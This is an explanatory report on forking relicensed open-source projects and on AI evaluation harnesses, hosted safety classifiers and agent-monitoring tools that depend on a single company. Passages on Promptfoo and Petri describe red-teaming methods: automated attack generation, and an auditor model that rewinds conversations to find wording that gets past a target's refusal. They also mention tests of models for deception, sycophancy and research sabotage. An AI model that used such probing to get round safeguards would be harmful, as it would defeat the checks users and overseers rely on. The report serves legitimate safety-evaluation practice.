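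The update channel, the server where installed copies of the software check for new versions, is easy to overlook. Robertson found that ClassicPress, a 2018 fork of the website software WordPress, still checks WordPress.org for plugin updates. OpenTofu faced a similar dependence early on. Terraform users download add-ons from a registry that HashiCorp runs, and soon after changing the licence, HashiCorp limited the registry to Terraform users, so OpenTofu built its own.

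The effort for users varies. Someone moving from Redict to Valkey replaces one package and moves a configuration file, according to Linuxiac. But Humanloop's customers could not have forked its hosted service, because they had no copy of it.

The owner can sometimes use the licence to make a fork awkward. In 2026 Nextcloud and the German hosting company IONOS announced Euro-Office, a fork of OnlyOffice for European public bodies that want to depend less on foreign suppliers. Anhaia reports that OnlyOffice accused the fork of violating the AGPL and that Euro-Office says it complies fully. The blog post *Begun the fork war has* identifies the disputed clause as section 7 of the AGPL.

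Section 7 lets a copyright holder add certain terms to the standard licence, including a requirement to preserve reasonable legal notices or author credits and a refusal to grant trademark rights. OnlyOffice's source files have long contained notices that require anyone who distributes the program to keep the original product logo, and that grant no trademark rights. Together, these would oblige a fork to display a logo it has no permission to use. But section 7 also lets recipients remove any restriction not on its list, so a dispute over the notices would depend on whether a logo counts as a reasonable credit. A team that wants to be able to fork a tool should therefore read the notices in its source files as well as the name of the licence.

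Some forks regain the original project's name by merging with it. The company Joyent controlled Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers. In 2014, programmers unhappy with that control started a fork called io.js and promised faster, more predictable releases. By 2015, Joyent's Scott Hammond agreed that Node.js was "best governed by a neutral, community-driven forum". The two projects merged that year under the Node.js name. The fork had lasted less than a year, but it moved control of Node.js from Joyent to a new foundation.

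### Two precedents from security testing

Databases are an imperfect guide to AI safety tools, because a database stays useful for years if somebody fixes its bugs, while a testing tool also needs a supply of new tests. Security scanners have the same need, and two of them have been forked.

Nessus checks the computers on a network for known weaknesses. Renaud Deraison released it in 1998 under the copyleft GPL and later co-founded a company, Tenable, around it. In October 2005 Tenable announced that version 3 would be closed source but still free of charge, and that version 2 would stay open. Deraison explained that hardly anyone outside the company had helped improve the scanning engine and that competitors were selling products built on it, much as Elastic would argue about Amazon 15 years later.

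Developers copied the open version of Nessus, Tenable's vulnerability scanner, and their project became OpenVAS. They had the engine but no right to Tenable's new tests, and without new tests a scanner misses every weakness discovered since the split. Greenbone, a German company founded in 2008, came to provide most of the tests for OpenVAS. It publishes a free set and sells a fuller one. People who had left one vendor thus came to depend partly on another, although the engine is still open and someone could fork it again.

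The second, more recent case is Semgrep, a tool that searches source code for patterns that suggest a security flaw. In December 2024 the company behind it tightened the licence on the detection rules its staff write and moved some features out of the free edition, while the engine stayed under an open licence. In January 2025 about ten security companies, many of them Semgrep's competitors, launched Opengrep, a fork of the engine.

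This is the more encouraging example for AI safety tools, because it shows that rivals will share the cost of an engine they all need when they prefer to compete on something else. But these companies had built the engine into products they sell. A bank that only ran Semgrep on its own code had much less reason to hire engineers for a fork.

An evaluation harness corresponds to the engine, and its task data to the tests or rules. Task data also goes stale, as models master the tasks or train on the answers. A group that forked a harness could probably keep the code running with a small team, but writing good new tasks every year would cost much more. (Trained models are harder still to continue from a copy, since the weights come without the data and methods that produced them.)

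### The projects nobody forked

Nearly all the cases above are forks that lasted, which makes forking look easier than it is. Of the roughly 18 relicensed projects in Foster's count, only five had sustained hard forks: Elasticsearch, Kibana, Terraform, Vault and Redis. Three companies' licence changes led to all five forks. Smaller attempts may have died without an announcement like Redict's, and a search for surviving forks would miss them.

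HashiCorp relicensed eight products on the same date and under the same terms, which makes them a fairer comparison than most. Foster found lasting forks of only two, Terraform and Vault. The most likely explanation is that more companies depended on those two.

MongoDB's license change in 2018 produced no fork either. Anyone could have continued the last AGPL version, but Amazon instead built its own service, DocumentDB, which works with software written for MongoDB. Linus Nyman, who studied the split between MySQL and its fork MariaDB, describes forking as a right that people seldom use, partly because it causes conflict and duplicates work.

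The absence of a fork doesn't prove that users suffered. They may have accepted the new terms, as most companies that run a database for themselves could, or switched to a substitute, or they may have been stuck. A list of relicensed projects doesn't show which of these happened, and finding out would require a survey of users, which none of these studies included.

### What a lasting fork needs

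A fork needs an open version recent enough to be worth continuing and people with the time to continue it. Experience with the code helps but isn't essential. Foster notes that older successful forks such as LibreOffice and MariaDB came from people already involved in the original project, while OpenSearch and OpenTofu managed with few or no such people.

Paid time is harder to do without. Suppose, with invented figures, that keeping a fork alive costs $1 million a year. A company that would lose $1.5 million under the owner's new terms will pay for the fork alone. Amazon is in roughly this position with OpenSearch. If the same loss were split among ten users, each would lose $150,000, and none would spend $1 million to avoid that. Each would also prefer that the others pay, because everyone can use the fork for free. They need an agreement to share the cost, and usually a neutral place to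 do the work.

A foundation can provide that place. The two forks that started in a foundation, Valkey and OpenTofu, drew regular contributors from more organisations than OpenSearch did under Amazon. However, OpenSearch survived for more than three years without a foundation, and foundations can lose developers too. According to Anhaia, the foundation behind LibreOffice has expelled more than 30 developers who work for Collabora, one of its contributors, over conflicts of interest.

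It also helps if people agree early on which fork to join. Valkey started eight days after Redis changed its licence, with well-known contributors and large companies behind it, which left little room for Redict, another fork. Users of open code can usually wait that long because their existing copies keep working, but they can't wait indefinitely for someone to replace a registry or a supply of tests.

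By these standards, many AI safety tools are poorly placed. Their users include nonprofits and government institutes, which are more like the ten small users than like Amazon. If such a group loses its harness, it loses time and the ability to compare new results with old ones, but no sales that would justify hiring a team. The large AI developers could most easily pay for a fork, but the harness is supposed to test their models. A fork funded by one of them might well survive, as OpenSearch did under Amazon, but it would give control of the test to a company with an interest in the score.

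## Evaluation harnesses that depend on one company

AI developers own some of the tools that test their models. In March 2026, OpenAI agreed to buy Promptfoo, a widely used testing tool. Two months later, Anthropic gave the nonprofit Meridian Labs a tool called Petri, which Anthropic had built to test models for deception and other misbehaviour. Inspect, the UK government's harness, has never belonged to an AI developer.

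People who rely on a company's harness can lose access to the tool or to their own records, as users of closed services have. Even if they keep access and the owner stays the same, new scores can become harder or impossible to compare with old ones. The tool may also favour its owner's models, which is a reasonable worry, but the evidence for it in these cases is only circumstantial.

### How a harness turns tasks into scores

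A harness sends prompts to a model and scores the answers. It also adds a system prompt (standing instructions the model receives first) and descriptions of any tools the model may use, and it sets the limit on each attempt and the scoring rules. Because models can answer the same prompt differently each time, the harness needs a rule for combining repeated attempts.

The score depends on these settings as well as on the model. If a model can solve 40 of 100 hacking tasks within 20 commands, and another 15 within 50, it scores 40% under one limit and 55% under the other, and both figures are correct. The rule for repeated attempts matters too. If a model solves a task half the time, a harness that averages three attempts will give it 50% on average, while a harness that counts any success will pass it with probability 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. The prompt's wording can also change the score. A scorer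 that accepts only "42" will fail a model that replies "The answer is 42", unless the prompt asks for the number alone.

Anthropic measured one such effect when it launched Petri in October 2025. Its researchers placed models as agents in fictional companies, put signs of wrongdoing among the files and scored whether the models tried to report it. GPT-5 averaged about 0.25 in the original scenario and under 0.05 when the researchers removed its freedom to act independently. The drop shows that a test's instructions can change its results a great deal, but because the researchers made the change deliberately, it doesn't show how far two harnesses would disagree by accident.

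Even an ordinary update can change how a harness marks answers. Promptfoo's *Release Notes* record that the tool added the time to all its marking instructions in November 2025. A month later it introduced severity levels for one kind of attack, which makes a server fetch an address it should not. Both changes were probably improvements, and both came before OpenAI bought the company. But a team that updated between two tests could have got a different score for an application that had not changed. Teams can avoid this by staying on one version throughout a comparison, or by re-marking old answers under the new rules, which Promptfoo's paid edition has allowed since July 2025.

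### Tools that closed after a deal

Humanloop's public notice of August 2025 gave customers of its hosted service 26 days to leave, but at least some of them knew earlier. Around 17 July, BillinghamJ posted in *Tell HN* an email from the company that already gave 8 September as the closing date. A customer who needed two months to move would have been about five weeks short counting from the public notice, but about one week short counting from the email.

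Customers could export their records through Humanloop's API, and the company offered separate help to those with very large logs. It planned to delete everything from its servers and backups soon after closing. Humanloop stopped charging customers on 30 July and promised refunds on annual subscriptions.

Neptune, an experiment tracker rather than a harness, stored the measurements that researchers take while training models. Its customers faced the same problem when OpenAI agreed on 3 December 2025 to buy it. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that, by Neptune's own count, more than 60,000 AI researchers had adopted its software. OpenAI was one of its users and wanted to build the tools "deep into our training stack" (OpenAI, 2025).

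Neptune gave customers of its hosted service three months to leave, an export tool and refunds for unused time, and promised not to pass their data to OpenAI (Neptune, 2025). It published guides for moving to at least six other products, but the last appeared only 16 days before the planned closure. Neptune warned that exports "can take days to weeks", so anyone who began in the final week risked losing part of their history. According to Neptune's *Service shutdown overview*, the company then permanently deleted any remaining customer data.

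Customers who ran Neptune on their own servers negotiated separate terms. They also had to save copies of the software, because Neptune planned to delete the downloads on 8 March.

According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, existing tests in the company's hosted Evals service would become read-only on 31 October 2026, a month before the scheduled shutdown. Users who wanted to change an old test while comparing it with a new one therefore had 150 days to do so instead of the full 180.

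| Service | First notice | Closing date | Notice | Help with leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanloop | About 17 July 2025 by email, 13 August in public | 8 September 2025 | About 53 days, or 26 | Export through the programming interface |
| Neptune (hosted) | 3 December 2025 | Planned for 5 March 2026, closed on 6 March | 92 days | Export tool and guides to other products |
| OpenAI Evals | 3 June 2026 | Scheduled for 30 November 2026 | 180 days | Guide to rebuilding tests by hand in Promptfoo |

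These companies behaved fairly responsibly. They gave notice, and the two that closed after a deal offered refunds and a way to export data. There is also no sign that Anthropic or OpenAI wanted to take a testing tool away from anyone. Anthropic wanted Humanloop's staff, and OpenAI wanted Neptune's technology for its own research. Customers lost the service anyway, so a buyer's good intentions towards rival models would not have protected them.

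### Moving 40 tests

Exporting the records is only part of leaving a harness. The following example uses invented figures, but its steps follow OpenAI's (2026) guide to migrating from Evals to Promptfoo.

A team has 40 tests on a hosted service that is about to close. Simple code scores 24 of them, a judge model scores 10, and the other six require the model being tested to use tools. The team has to recreate the prompts, model settings, test cases and scoring rules in a configuration file. At half an hour for each simple test, three hours for each judged test and eight hours for each test with tools, this takes 12 + 30 + 48 = 90 hours, or a little over two weeks of work for one person.

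Next the team runs both harnesses on the same version of the same model, with any stored answers turned off so that each run gets new ones. The model passes 30 of the 40 tests (75%) with the old harness and 25 (62.5%) with the new one, a drop that can't mean the model got worse, since it hasn't changed.

It is hard to tell the cause from the totals. The harnesses gave the same result on 31 tests, while seven tests passed only in the old harness and two passed only in the new one. If the harnesses were equally strict and each of the nine disagreements were an independent coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur about 18% of the time. The team therefore has to read the logs of those nine tests to find out why the results differ.

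| Cause of the difference | Passed only in the old harness | Passed only in the new harness |
|---|---|---|
| The new scorer rejects correct answers with extra punctuation | 3 | 0 |
| The new harness stops the model after 20 commands, the old one after 50 | 2 | 0 |
| The old judge accepted an answer that is wrong | 1 | 0 |
| The result changes from run to run in both harnesses | 1 | 2 |

The team repairs the scorer and raises the limit, which restores five passes. The new harness now passes 30 tests, as many as the old one, but their results still differ on four, which a comparison of the totals alone would miss. The team should keep the new judge's verdict, since it is right, and publish both sets of results for the changeover so that readers can connect the old scores to the new ones.

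If the old service had closed before this comparison, the team could still have run the new scorer on the old answers, provided it had exported them. That would have exposed the punctuation problem and the judge's mistake, but the team could not have repeated the old runs to find out which results were due to chance. Without exported answers, it could not have explained why the two percentages differed.

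OpenAI's guide warns that text-similarity scores may differ between the two systems, and it advises users to check any rebuilt scorer, especially a judge model, before relying on it. Moving takes more work as the tests grow in number and complexity. A company with 40 tests can move in a month, while a safety institute with hundreds of tests that use tools might need most of a year.

### Promptfoo since OpenAI bought it

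Promptfoo is mainly a tool for red teaming, or attacking a system to find its weaknesses. It uses AI models to generate attacks, sends them to a company's chatbot or agent, records which ones work and refines them. Ian Webster wrote the first version in his spare time while working at the chat company Discord, according to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*. The company he later co-founded raised about $23.4 million. By the time of the sale, it said more than 350,000 developers had used the tool, including teams at over a quarter of the Fortune 500.

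On 9 March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for running AI agents inside companies, and continue developing the open-source project. The Next Web reported that OpenAI also promised to keep the current licence. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, Webster and D'Angelo promised that the tool would keep supporting "a diverse range of providers and models".

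These promises have held so far. According to Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026), Promptfoo still had its MIT licence in November and had published a new version on 25 October. In April, its project page still offered comparisons with models from Anthropic and other suppliers.

Eight months is a short trial, though, since Redis kept a similar promise for more than five years before breaking it. Both companies made their promises on their own authority. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source projects, scanned Promptfoo's files in June and found a code of conduct and a security policy but no governance document. Users outside OpenAI have no published right to take part in a decision to change the terms.

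A list of supported models is also weak evidence of equal treatment. OpenAI could keep every rival on the list but add support for their new features months after its own. Promptfoo's release notes show that before the sale, the tool added support for GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro all in November 2025. Outsiders could use that as a baseline and measure how long Promptfoo has taken to support each company's new models since the sale.

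The newsletter of the software company TinyFish reported that Promptfoo's default red-team grader already ran on GPT-5, a choice that seems to predate the sale. OpenAI will close GPT-5 to ordinary customers on 11 December 2026. If the grader still uses it, the default will have to change, and users who rely on the default will have their results graded by a different model.

OpenAI could use its position to steer people towards its own products, and it did direct Evals users to Promptfoo. But this move made them less dependent on OpenAI, because they went from a service that only OpenAI could run to open code that they can keep on their own machines. Some of what Promptfoo does may still depend on the company. Agent Security Index says the free edition covers up to 10,000 probes a month. Anyone could delete such a limit from open code, so red teaming probably relies partly on a service that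 the company operates.

At least one developer left on principle and wrote a separate harness called Rubric. In *Why I built a neutral LLM eval framework after Promptfoo joined OpenAI*, Rashed objects that AI developers increasingly own the tools used to evaluate them, which he sees as a conflict of interest. He doesn't accuse OpenAI of changing any result.

### Why Anthropic gave Petri away

In Petri, an AI model does most of the test design. The user supplies a short description of a situation, and an auditor model turns it into a conversation with the model under test (the "target"). A judge model then scores the transcript.

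Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* illustrates this with a user who doesn't realise they are near the start of a manic episode. Writing as this user, the auditor might claim to have been awake for two days and ask for help emptying their savings and driving to Nevada that night. If the target urges the user to talk to someone first, the auditor can return the conversation to an earlier point and try a milder request, such as help with a spontaneous road trip. Only the auditor keeps a record of the abandoned attempt, so it can test whether a small change of wording avoids the refusal.

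The auditor can also invent tools for the target and make up their results, so researchers don't have to build a working environment for every test. The judge then scores the target from 1 to 10 on qualities such as sycophancy, and cites messages to justify each score. It also rates the test, including how realistic the scenario was and whether the auditor did its job. A low score for bad behaviour means little if the auditor never created the situation it was supposed to test.

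Whoever controls Petri can influence the result through the scenarios, the auditor's instructions and the judge's standards. When Anthropic first published the tool, it tested 14 models on 111 scenarios and found that its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest overall score for misaligned behaviour, slightly below GPT-5's. Safety Research's early *Tutorial* for Petri used Claude models as auditor, target and judge, although users could replace any of them.

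This result doesn't show that the test was unfair, although results like it make people suspicious. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may simply have behaved best. Anthropic called the evaluation "very provisional" and said that its model's habit of speculating about being tested complicated the comparison. It also published the tool, so others could check. They could give the same transcripts to judge models from several developers and see whether the ranking changes. Outsiders would also need to write new scenarios, because a fair judge can't correct for scenarios that happen to favor one company's models.

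In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs so that the tool would remain independent of any AI developer and people would see its results as "neutral and credible". By then Anthropic had used Petri to assess every new Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK AI Security Institute relied on it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. A government that tests several companies' models has reason to prefer a tool that none of those companies controls.

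The transfer came with a third version of Petri, which lets users adjust the auditor and target separately. An add-on makes tests more realistic by using a model's actual system prompt and surrounding software. Meridian Labs now decides what goes into the official version, so Anthropic can no longer change the standard test on its own. Like any user, Anthropic can still choose the judge and scenarios when it tests its own models, so readers of any result still need to know who ran the test and with which settings.

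### Apollo's move to Inspect

Apollo Research, which tests advanced AI agents, replaced its own harness with Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute had released as open source in May 2024. Apollo switched even though it had used its own harness for tens of thousands of test runs and nobody could change that harness without its consent. It explains why in *Apollo is adopting Inspect*.

Apollo expected four drawbacks to moving to Inspect. It would have less control over major design decisions, which already mattered because Apollo's harness prioritised type safety, a way of catching programming mistakes before the code runs, and Inspect did not. A general tool would also be more complicated than one built for Apollo's own needs. New features might take longer because Apollo would have to persuade someone else to add them. Moving the existing tests could take weeks and introduce new bugs.

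But Apollo had found it "quite painful" to rewrite its tests whenever a partner used a different harness. A shared harness would make tests easier to exchange and spare each organisation from solving the same problems, such as how to isolate dangerous code. After trying Inspect for three months, Apollo concluded that it could handle their existing tests. Apollo also expected to get features that would have taken it months to build.

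Inspect's developers helped persuade Apollo to use it. They often answered complex questions within hours, and added many features the morning after Apollo asked for them. A company could hardly respond faster to a paying customer, and Apollo did not need a formal vote to get this help. Apollo still took a risk, because the team could become less responsive if its budget or priorities changed. It judged that the team would maintain Inspect for "at least a few years".

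Other organisations also rely on Inspect. The evaluator METR built its own platform on it and contributes code, and more than 240 people have contributed in all, according to the UK AI Security Institute. This makes Inspect harder for any one organisation to replace, but it also gives more people the experience to maintain it if the institute stopped doing so.

When Apollo explained its confidence, it named JJ Allaire, who led the Inspect team at the institute. Allaire is now a founder at Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that works with the institute on Inspect and is the new home of Petri, whose original version ran on Inspect. A funding crisis or a bad decision at Meridian could therefore affect two of the main tools for testing AI models, even though no AI developer owns either.

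## Monitoring tools and safety classifiers run as a service

When a team uses a hosted safety tool, the team's software sends each text or action over the internet to the owner's computers, which return a score or a verdict. The owner can therefore change the tool for every customer at once or switch it off. Customers can't fork it because they never had the code or the trained model, whereas a team that installs a testing harness has a copy that keeps working if the owner loses interest.

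A vendor can shut off a safety service with almost no warning. Smyte scanned posts for abuse, harassment and spam on behalf of other websites until Twitter bought it in 2018. Twitter cut those websites off 30 minutes after it announced the purchase, according to Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding* (2025). The shutdown stopped npm, which distributes JavaScript packages, from publishing packages or registering users, and some customers had contracts that ran for several years, 9to5Mac (2018) reported. Twitter's vice-president of engineering said that checks on Smyte's business had found problems, and that Twitter could not keep collecting customers' data and meet its own standards (About-Fraud). If so, Twitter had a reason to act fast. A contract might have entitled npm to compensation, but it would not have restored the service that morning.

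### How Perspective scores a comment

Google's Perspective API is a much larger case, and Google has given far more notice. An API is an interface through which one program sends requests to another. Jigsaw, a Google unit, launched Perspective in 2017 as a free classifier to help websites moderate comments. According to Google's *When computers learn to swear*, Perspective learned from hundreds of thousands of comments that human reviewers had labelled. It scored new comments by their similarity to comments that people called toxic or likely to make someone leave a conversation.

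A website sends a comment to Perspective API and gets back a score between 0 and 1. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) explains that the score reflects the model's confidence that the comment is toxic, assuming that half of all comments are. It doesn't measure how harmful the comment is or how many readers would object. Each user picks their own threshold. Discourse, which makes forum software, suggested about 0.85 for warning people before they posted, while many researchers counted anything above 0.5 as toxic. At those thresholds, a comment that scored 0.6 would count as toxic in the research but would not trigger a warning on the forum.

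Perspective spread widely in both moderation and research. According to Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI*, more than 1,000 partners have used it in 18 languages, almost two billion times a day, and it helped the New York Times triple the number of articles open to comments. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 research papers that used or studied it. Of these, 83 tested Perspective itself, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 used it to study online discussion, 29 used it to filter training data, and 18 were critiques. It also became the scorer for RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings used to test whether models continue with toxic text, and for part of HELM, a benchmark that compares many language models. Anyone who wanted results comparable to those then had to use Perspective too.

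Some AI developers used Perspective to filter flagged text out of their training data, and researchers then used it to score language models. Using the same classifier for both made some of its mistakes hard to see. For example, Perspective flags African-American English too often, so a filtered model is trained on less of that dialect and rarely writes it. The model then gets a good score from Perspective, which doesn't reveal the mistake.

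Hartmann and colleagues argue that Perspective was never fit for such a central role. They also acknowledge that Jigsaw published more about its tool than its closed competitors did, which is partly why its faults are so well known. Perspective detected hate speech poorly in real-world tests, but academic models did worse.

### Published comparisons that changed

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, with good reason, since slurs and coded language change. But users could not stay on an old version, and Jigsaw told them it could not announce every update.

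The consequences became clear in 2023, when Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, sent old texts back to the service. The published scores for RealToxicityPrompts dated from before September 2020. By February 2023, the number of prompts that Perspective considered toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, although the prompts were the same. (The paper calls this a 49% decrease, but its own counts give 46%.)

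The researchers then rescored the stored output of 37 models in HELM. The share of toxic output changed for 13 models, which caused 24 changes in the ranking because a model can also lose its place when another passes it. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd. No other model moved more than five places, and the least toxic ones hardly moved. The researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models ranked best, as they had before the rescoring. HELM was about six months old at the time.

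Comparisons between methods for making models less toxic could also be misleading, because researchers often copied older methods' scores from earlier papers and ran Perspective only on their own method's output. If the classifier had become more lenient in the meantime, the new method would look better even if it produced equally toxic text. The published worst-case toxicity score for one method, UDDIA, was 33.2%. Rescoring the same text a few months later gave 23.6%, but UDDIA now compared less well with the other methods than it had in print. Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement that would explain the change.

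The models in that study are long obsolete, but classifiers that change behind a fixed name are still common. OpenAI offers a free moderation service that scores text and images in 13 categories of harm. At its launch, OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model* said that customers' thresholds "should work very similarly" with later models, because the scores now represented probabilities. OpenAI is more cautious in its current documentation, which says that it plans to upgrade the model continuously and that policies based on the scores "may need recalibration over time". Hartmann and colleagues criticise the service for offering only a name that always points to the latest version. However, OpenAI also lists a dated version from September 2024, so customers can avoid silent changes by requesting it.

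### A flag rate that rises from 2% to 3%

In a hypothetical example, a company stores 10,000 of its chatbot's answers from January, of which the hosted classifier flagged 200 (2%) at the time. In February the classifier's owner updates it, and when the company resubmits the answers, the new version flags 300 (3%). The increase comes from the classifier rather than the chatbot, because the answers are the same.

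| | New version flags it | New version does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version flagged it | 170 | 30 | 200 |
| Old version did not | 130 | 9,670 | 9,800 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

The total rose by 100, but 160 verdicts changed. Staff can read those 160 answers to see whether the new version catches more real harm or raises more false alarms. Dividing every new total by 1.5 would restore the old percentage for January but would not show which answers deserved a flag.

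In practice the chatbot is likely to change too. Suppose the company switches to a new model in March, and the updated classifier flags 360 of 10,000 March answers. The company's chart now shows a rise from 2% to 3.6%. Because it rescored the January answers, it can split the rise in two:

(3.6% − 2.0%) = (3.0% − 2.0%) + (3.6% − 3.0%)

The classifier accounts for 1.0 percentage point, and the other 0.6 comes from the chatbot or the people using it. If neither had changed, two samples of this size would differ by at least 0.6 points only about 2% of the time. To separate the effect of the new model from that of its users, the company would have to give the old and new models the same prompts.

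If the company had kept only the percentages, it could not have divided the rise at all. It needs these records:

| Record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| The text of each answer and its prompt | Scoring old answers with the new classifier |
| The raw score and the threshold | Telling a changed score from a changed threshold |
| The classifier's version, or the date of scoring if it has none | Finding out when the classifier changed |
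| The chatbot's version and standing instructions | Finding out when the chatbot changed |
| A fixed control set with its earlier scores | Noticing a change that nobody announced |

Pozzobon and colleagues recommended a control set for benchmarks such as HELM. The benchmark's maintainers would rescore the set whenever they added a model, and rescore every older model if the results had changed. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of AI models that mark essays, used a control set of 12 essays and sent it to each judge model three times. One judge, Sonnet 4, failed on all 12 because its provider had restricted access partway through the study. The study lists its hypothesis of silent drift as refuted.

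Twelve texts are enough to show that a judge is no longer available, but detecting subtler changes takes more. In the example above, 12 randomly chosen answers would miss all 160 changed verdicts about 82% of the time. With 300 answers, the chance of missing them all falls below 1%.

Keeping the text poses a privacy risk, since conversations often contain personal information. The owner's usage limits can also slow rescoring. OpenAI's moderation service allows free-tier customers 5,000 requests a day, so the company in the example would need two days to rescore its 10,000 answers one at a time.

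### The end of Perspective

Jigsaw will close Perspective on 31 December 2026. According to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw stopped accepting new requests for access or higher limits after February, so existing users had at least ten months to prepare. Jigsaw says it is closing the service because there is "less demand for a standalone tool" now that AI has improved, and because it wants to work on other problems. It offers no direct help with moving to another tool and names no replacement, although it notes that Perspective inspired "various tools".

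The first reason is plausible, because general language models can now do much of this work. Discourse's staff have contacted the customers who used Perspective and are moving them to AI models, which they call "very cheap" and include in every hosting plan. They say these models can also take account of each community's rules. One forum owner, however, wrote that Perspective was the only toxicity tool they had, because Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 was no longer good enough for their community. Another participant suggested a newer version of Gemini.

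Anyone can copy Discourse's Perspective plugin from GitHub, but from January the service it sends comments to will no longer respond. An open licence on the connecting software therefore gives little protection against losing the service.

Ten months is enough time for a forum to switch classifiers, because it only needs sensible scores from now on. Researchers who want to compare next year's models with last year's need Perspective's own scores, which nobody will be able to produce for new text after December. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, so anyone who builds a new classifier can run it on the same texts and measure how its scores differ. They released identifiers instead of the texts, partly to respect the original datasets' terms, so users must fetch the texts themselves, and some may have disappeared.

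They also asked Jigsaw to release the models and the instructions it gave human labellers, where it has the right to do so. Researchers could then have kept running the old classifier. Jigsaw's notice doesn't mention a release.

### Judge models that their developers retire

A vendor can withdraw a hosted judge model in the same way. HealthBench, for example, used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to decide whether medical answers met criteria that physicians wrote. In September 2026, *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) still used GPT-4.1 on HealthBench to stay consistent with the original test. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1, along with other judge models, in January and recommends GPT-6 Luna as its replacement.

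OpenAI gave half its stated minimum notice for this shutdown, prompting a complaint on its developer forum that it came "without required notice". OpenAI's policy allows a faster timetable for safety or compliance reasons, but its list of retirements gives no reason for this one. Customers should not plan around a minimum notice period that the vendor can shorten.

The effect of changing the judge model depends on how the scores are used. *MedPsy* (2026) used three open-weight judge models to score medical models on HealthBench. The main conclusions held under all three, apart from a small swap between two closely related models, but one judge gave consistently higher scores and another consistently lower ones. Changing the judge would therefore usually not have altered which of two models scored higher, but it would have altered a reported score such as 60%.

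*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports more pessimistic results. Across nearly 15,000 judge calls, it found that a new judge can shift the scores, rank the answers differently or no longer tell them apart. The two findings are compatible because the ranking of individual answers can change while a model's average score stays much the same.

The study recommends trying the new judge on a frozen set of examples before using it for anything important. Suppose the old judge gave three answers 60, 70 and 80. If the new one gives them 50, 60 and 70, adding 10 points restores the old scale. If it gives them 60, 50 and 70, the first two have changed places, and no adjustment of the whole scale can restore their order without reversing other answers. The team then has to rescore its old answers with the new judge. If the new judge's scores don't separate good answers from bad ones, the team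 should not publish them.

Rescoring is easiest when the harness generates and grades answers in separate steps, as the UK AI Security Institute's version of HealthBench does. A team with stored answers can then compare the old and new judges within the notice period, probably in a few days. Requesting a dated version of the judge prevents silent changes in the meantime, but the owner can still retire that version. A team that runs an open-weight judge itself doesn't face this deadline.

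### Who keeps the records of AI agents

A monitoring tool records the prompts an AI agent received, its replies, the tools it used and what each step cost. If an agent deletes the wrong files, these records may be the only way to find out why. Customers of a hosted monitoring tool therefore depend on the tool's owner for past records as well as for the software.

Langfuse is among the most widely used of these tools. It has more than 2,000 paying customers and is used by 63 of the Fortune 500 companies, according to *Open-source LLM Observability* (2026), a notice from Orrick, the law firm that represented Langfuse. The database company ClickHouse bought Langfuse in January 2026. In April, the networking company Cisco announced that it intended to buy Galileo, another well-known tool. Neither ClickHouse nor Cisco is a leading AI developer, so they have less interest in how a particular model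 scores than OpenAI has in Promptfoo's results.

In June 2025, before its sale to ClickHouse, Langfuse put all its product features under the permissive MIT licence, including some it had reserved for paying customers, such as scoring by judge models (Langfuse's *How did we get here?*). ClickHouse says that the core features will keep that licence and that customers can still run the tool on their own servers. In *Langfuse joins ClickHouse* (Deichmann, Klingen and Rawert, 2026), the founders also promised to stay committed to open source and said there were "no immediate changes" to how people use Langfuse.

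These promises bind nobody outside the two companies, but users who run Langfuse themselves don't have to rely on them much, because they have the code, permission to develop it and their own records. However, these users now depend on one company for both the monitoring tool and the database it runs on. Customers of the hosted version, Langfuse Cloud, are in a weaker position, although they could move to their own servers as long as the open version remains up to date.

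OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for records of what software does, could make such moves easier. Its format for AI systems gives standard names to details such as the company that supplied the model, the amount of text it processed and the tool an agent called. If an application writes its records this way, its owner can send new records to a different monitoring tool without rewriting the code that produces them. The owner could also send new records to two tools for a month and compare the results.

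The format is unfinished. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* still has the status "Development". Version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's supplier from "gen_ai.system" to "gen_ai.provider.name", so a saved search for the old name would miss records in the new format. To limit such problems, OpenTelemetry asks existing software to keep producing the older format unless users choose the new one. Later versions have mostly added things, such as a standard record for evaluation results, according to the database company Greptime (2026). In June 2026 the AI formats moved to their own project, which had made no official release by 21 August, according to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026). Greptime and the company Wang writes for both sell products for this kind of data, so neither source has an obvious reason to understate how finished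 the format is.

Even with a common format, a customer that switches vendors still has to export its old records from the previous vendor and rebuild its charts and alerts. A common format also doesn't make classifiers' scores comparable, since a 0.7 in the same field can mean different things for two classifiers.

### What a central service does better

When people invent a new insult or a new kind of scam, the owner of a hosted classifier can update it for every customer within hours. If each customer ran a separate copy, many would install the update late or not at all. The owner may also notice the problem first, because it sees traffic from many websites. Jigsaw's control over Perspective allowed it to change researchers' results without telling them, but also to correct mistakes for everyone. In early tests, Perspective rated the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic, an error that could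 have persisted in thousands of copies if customers had installed their own.

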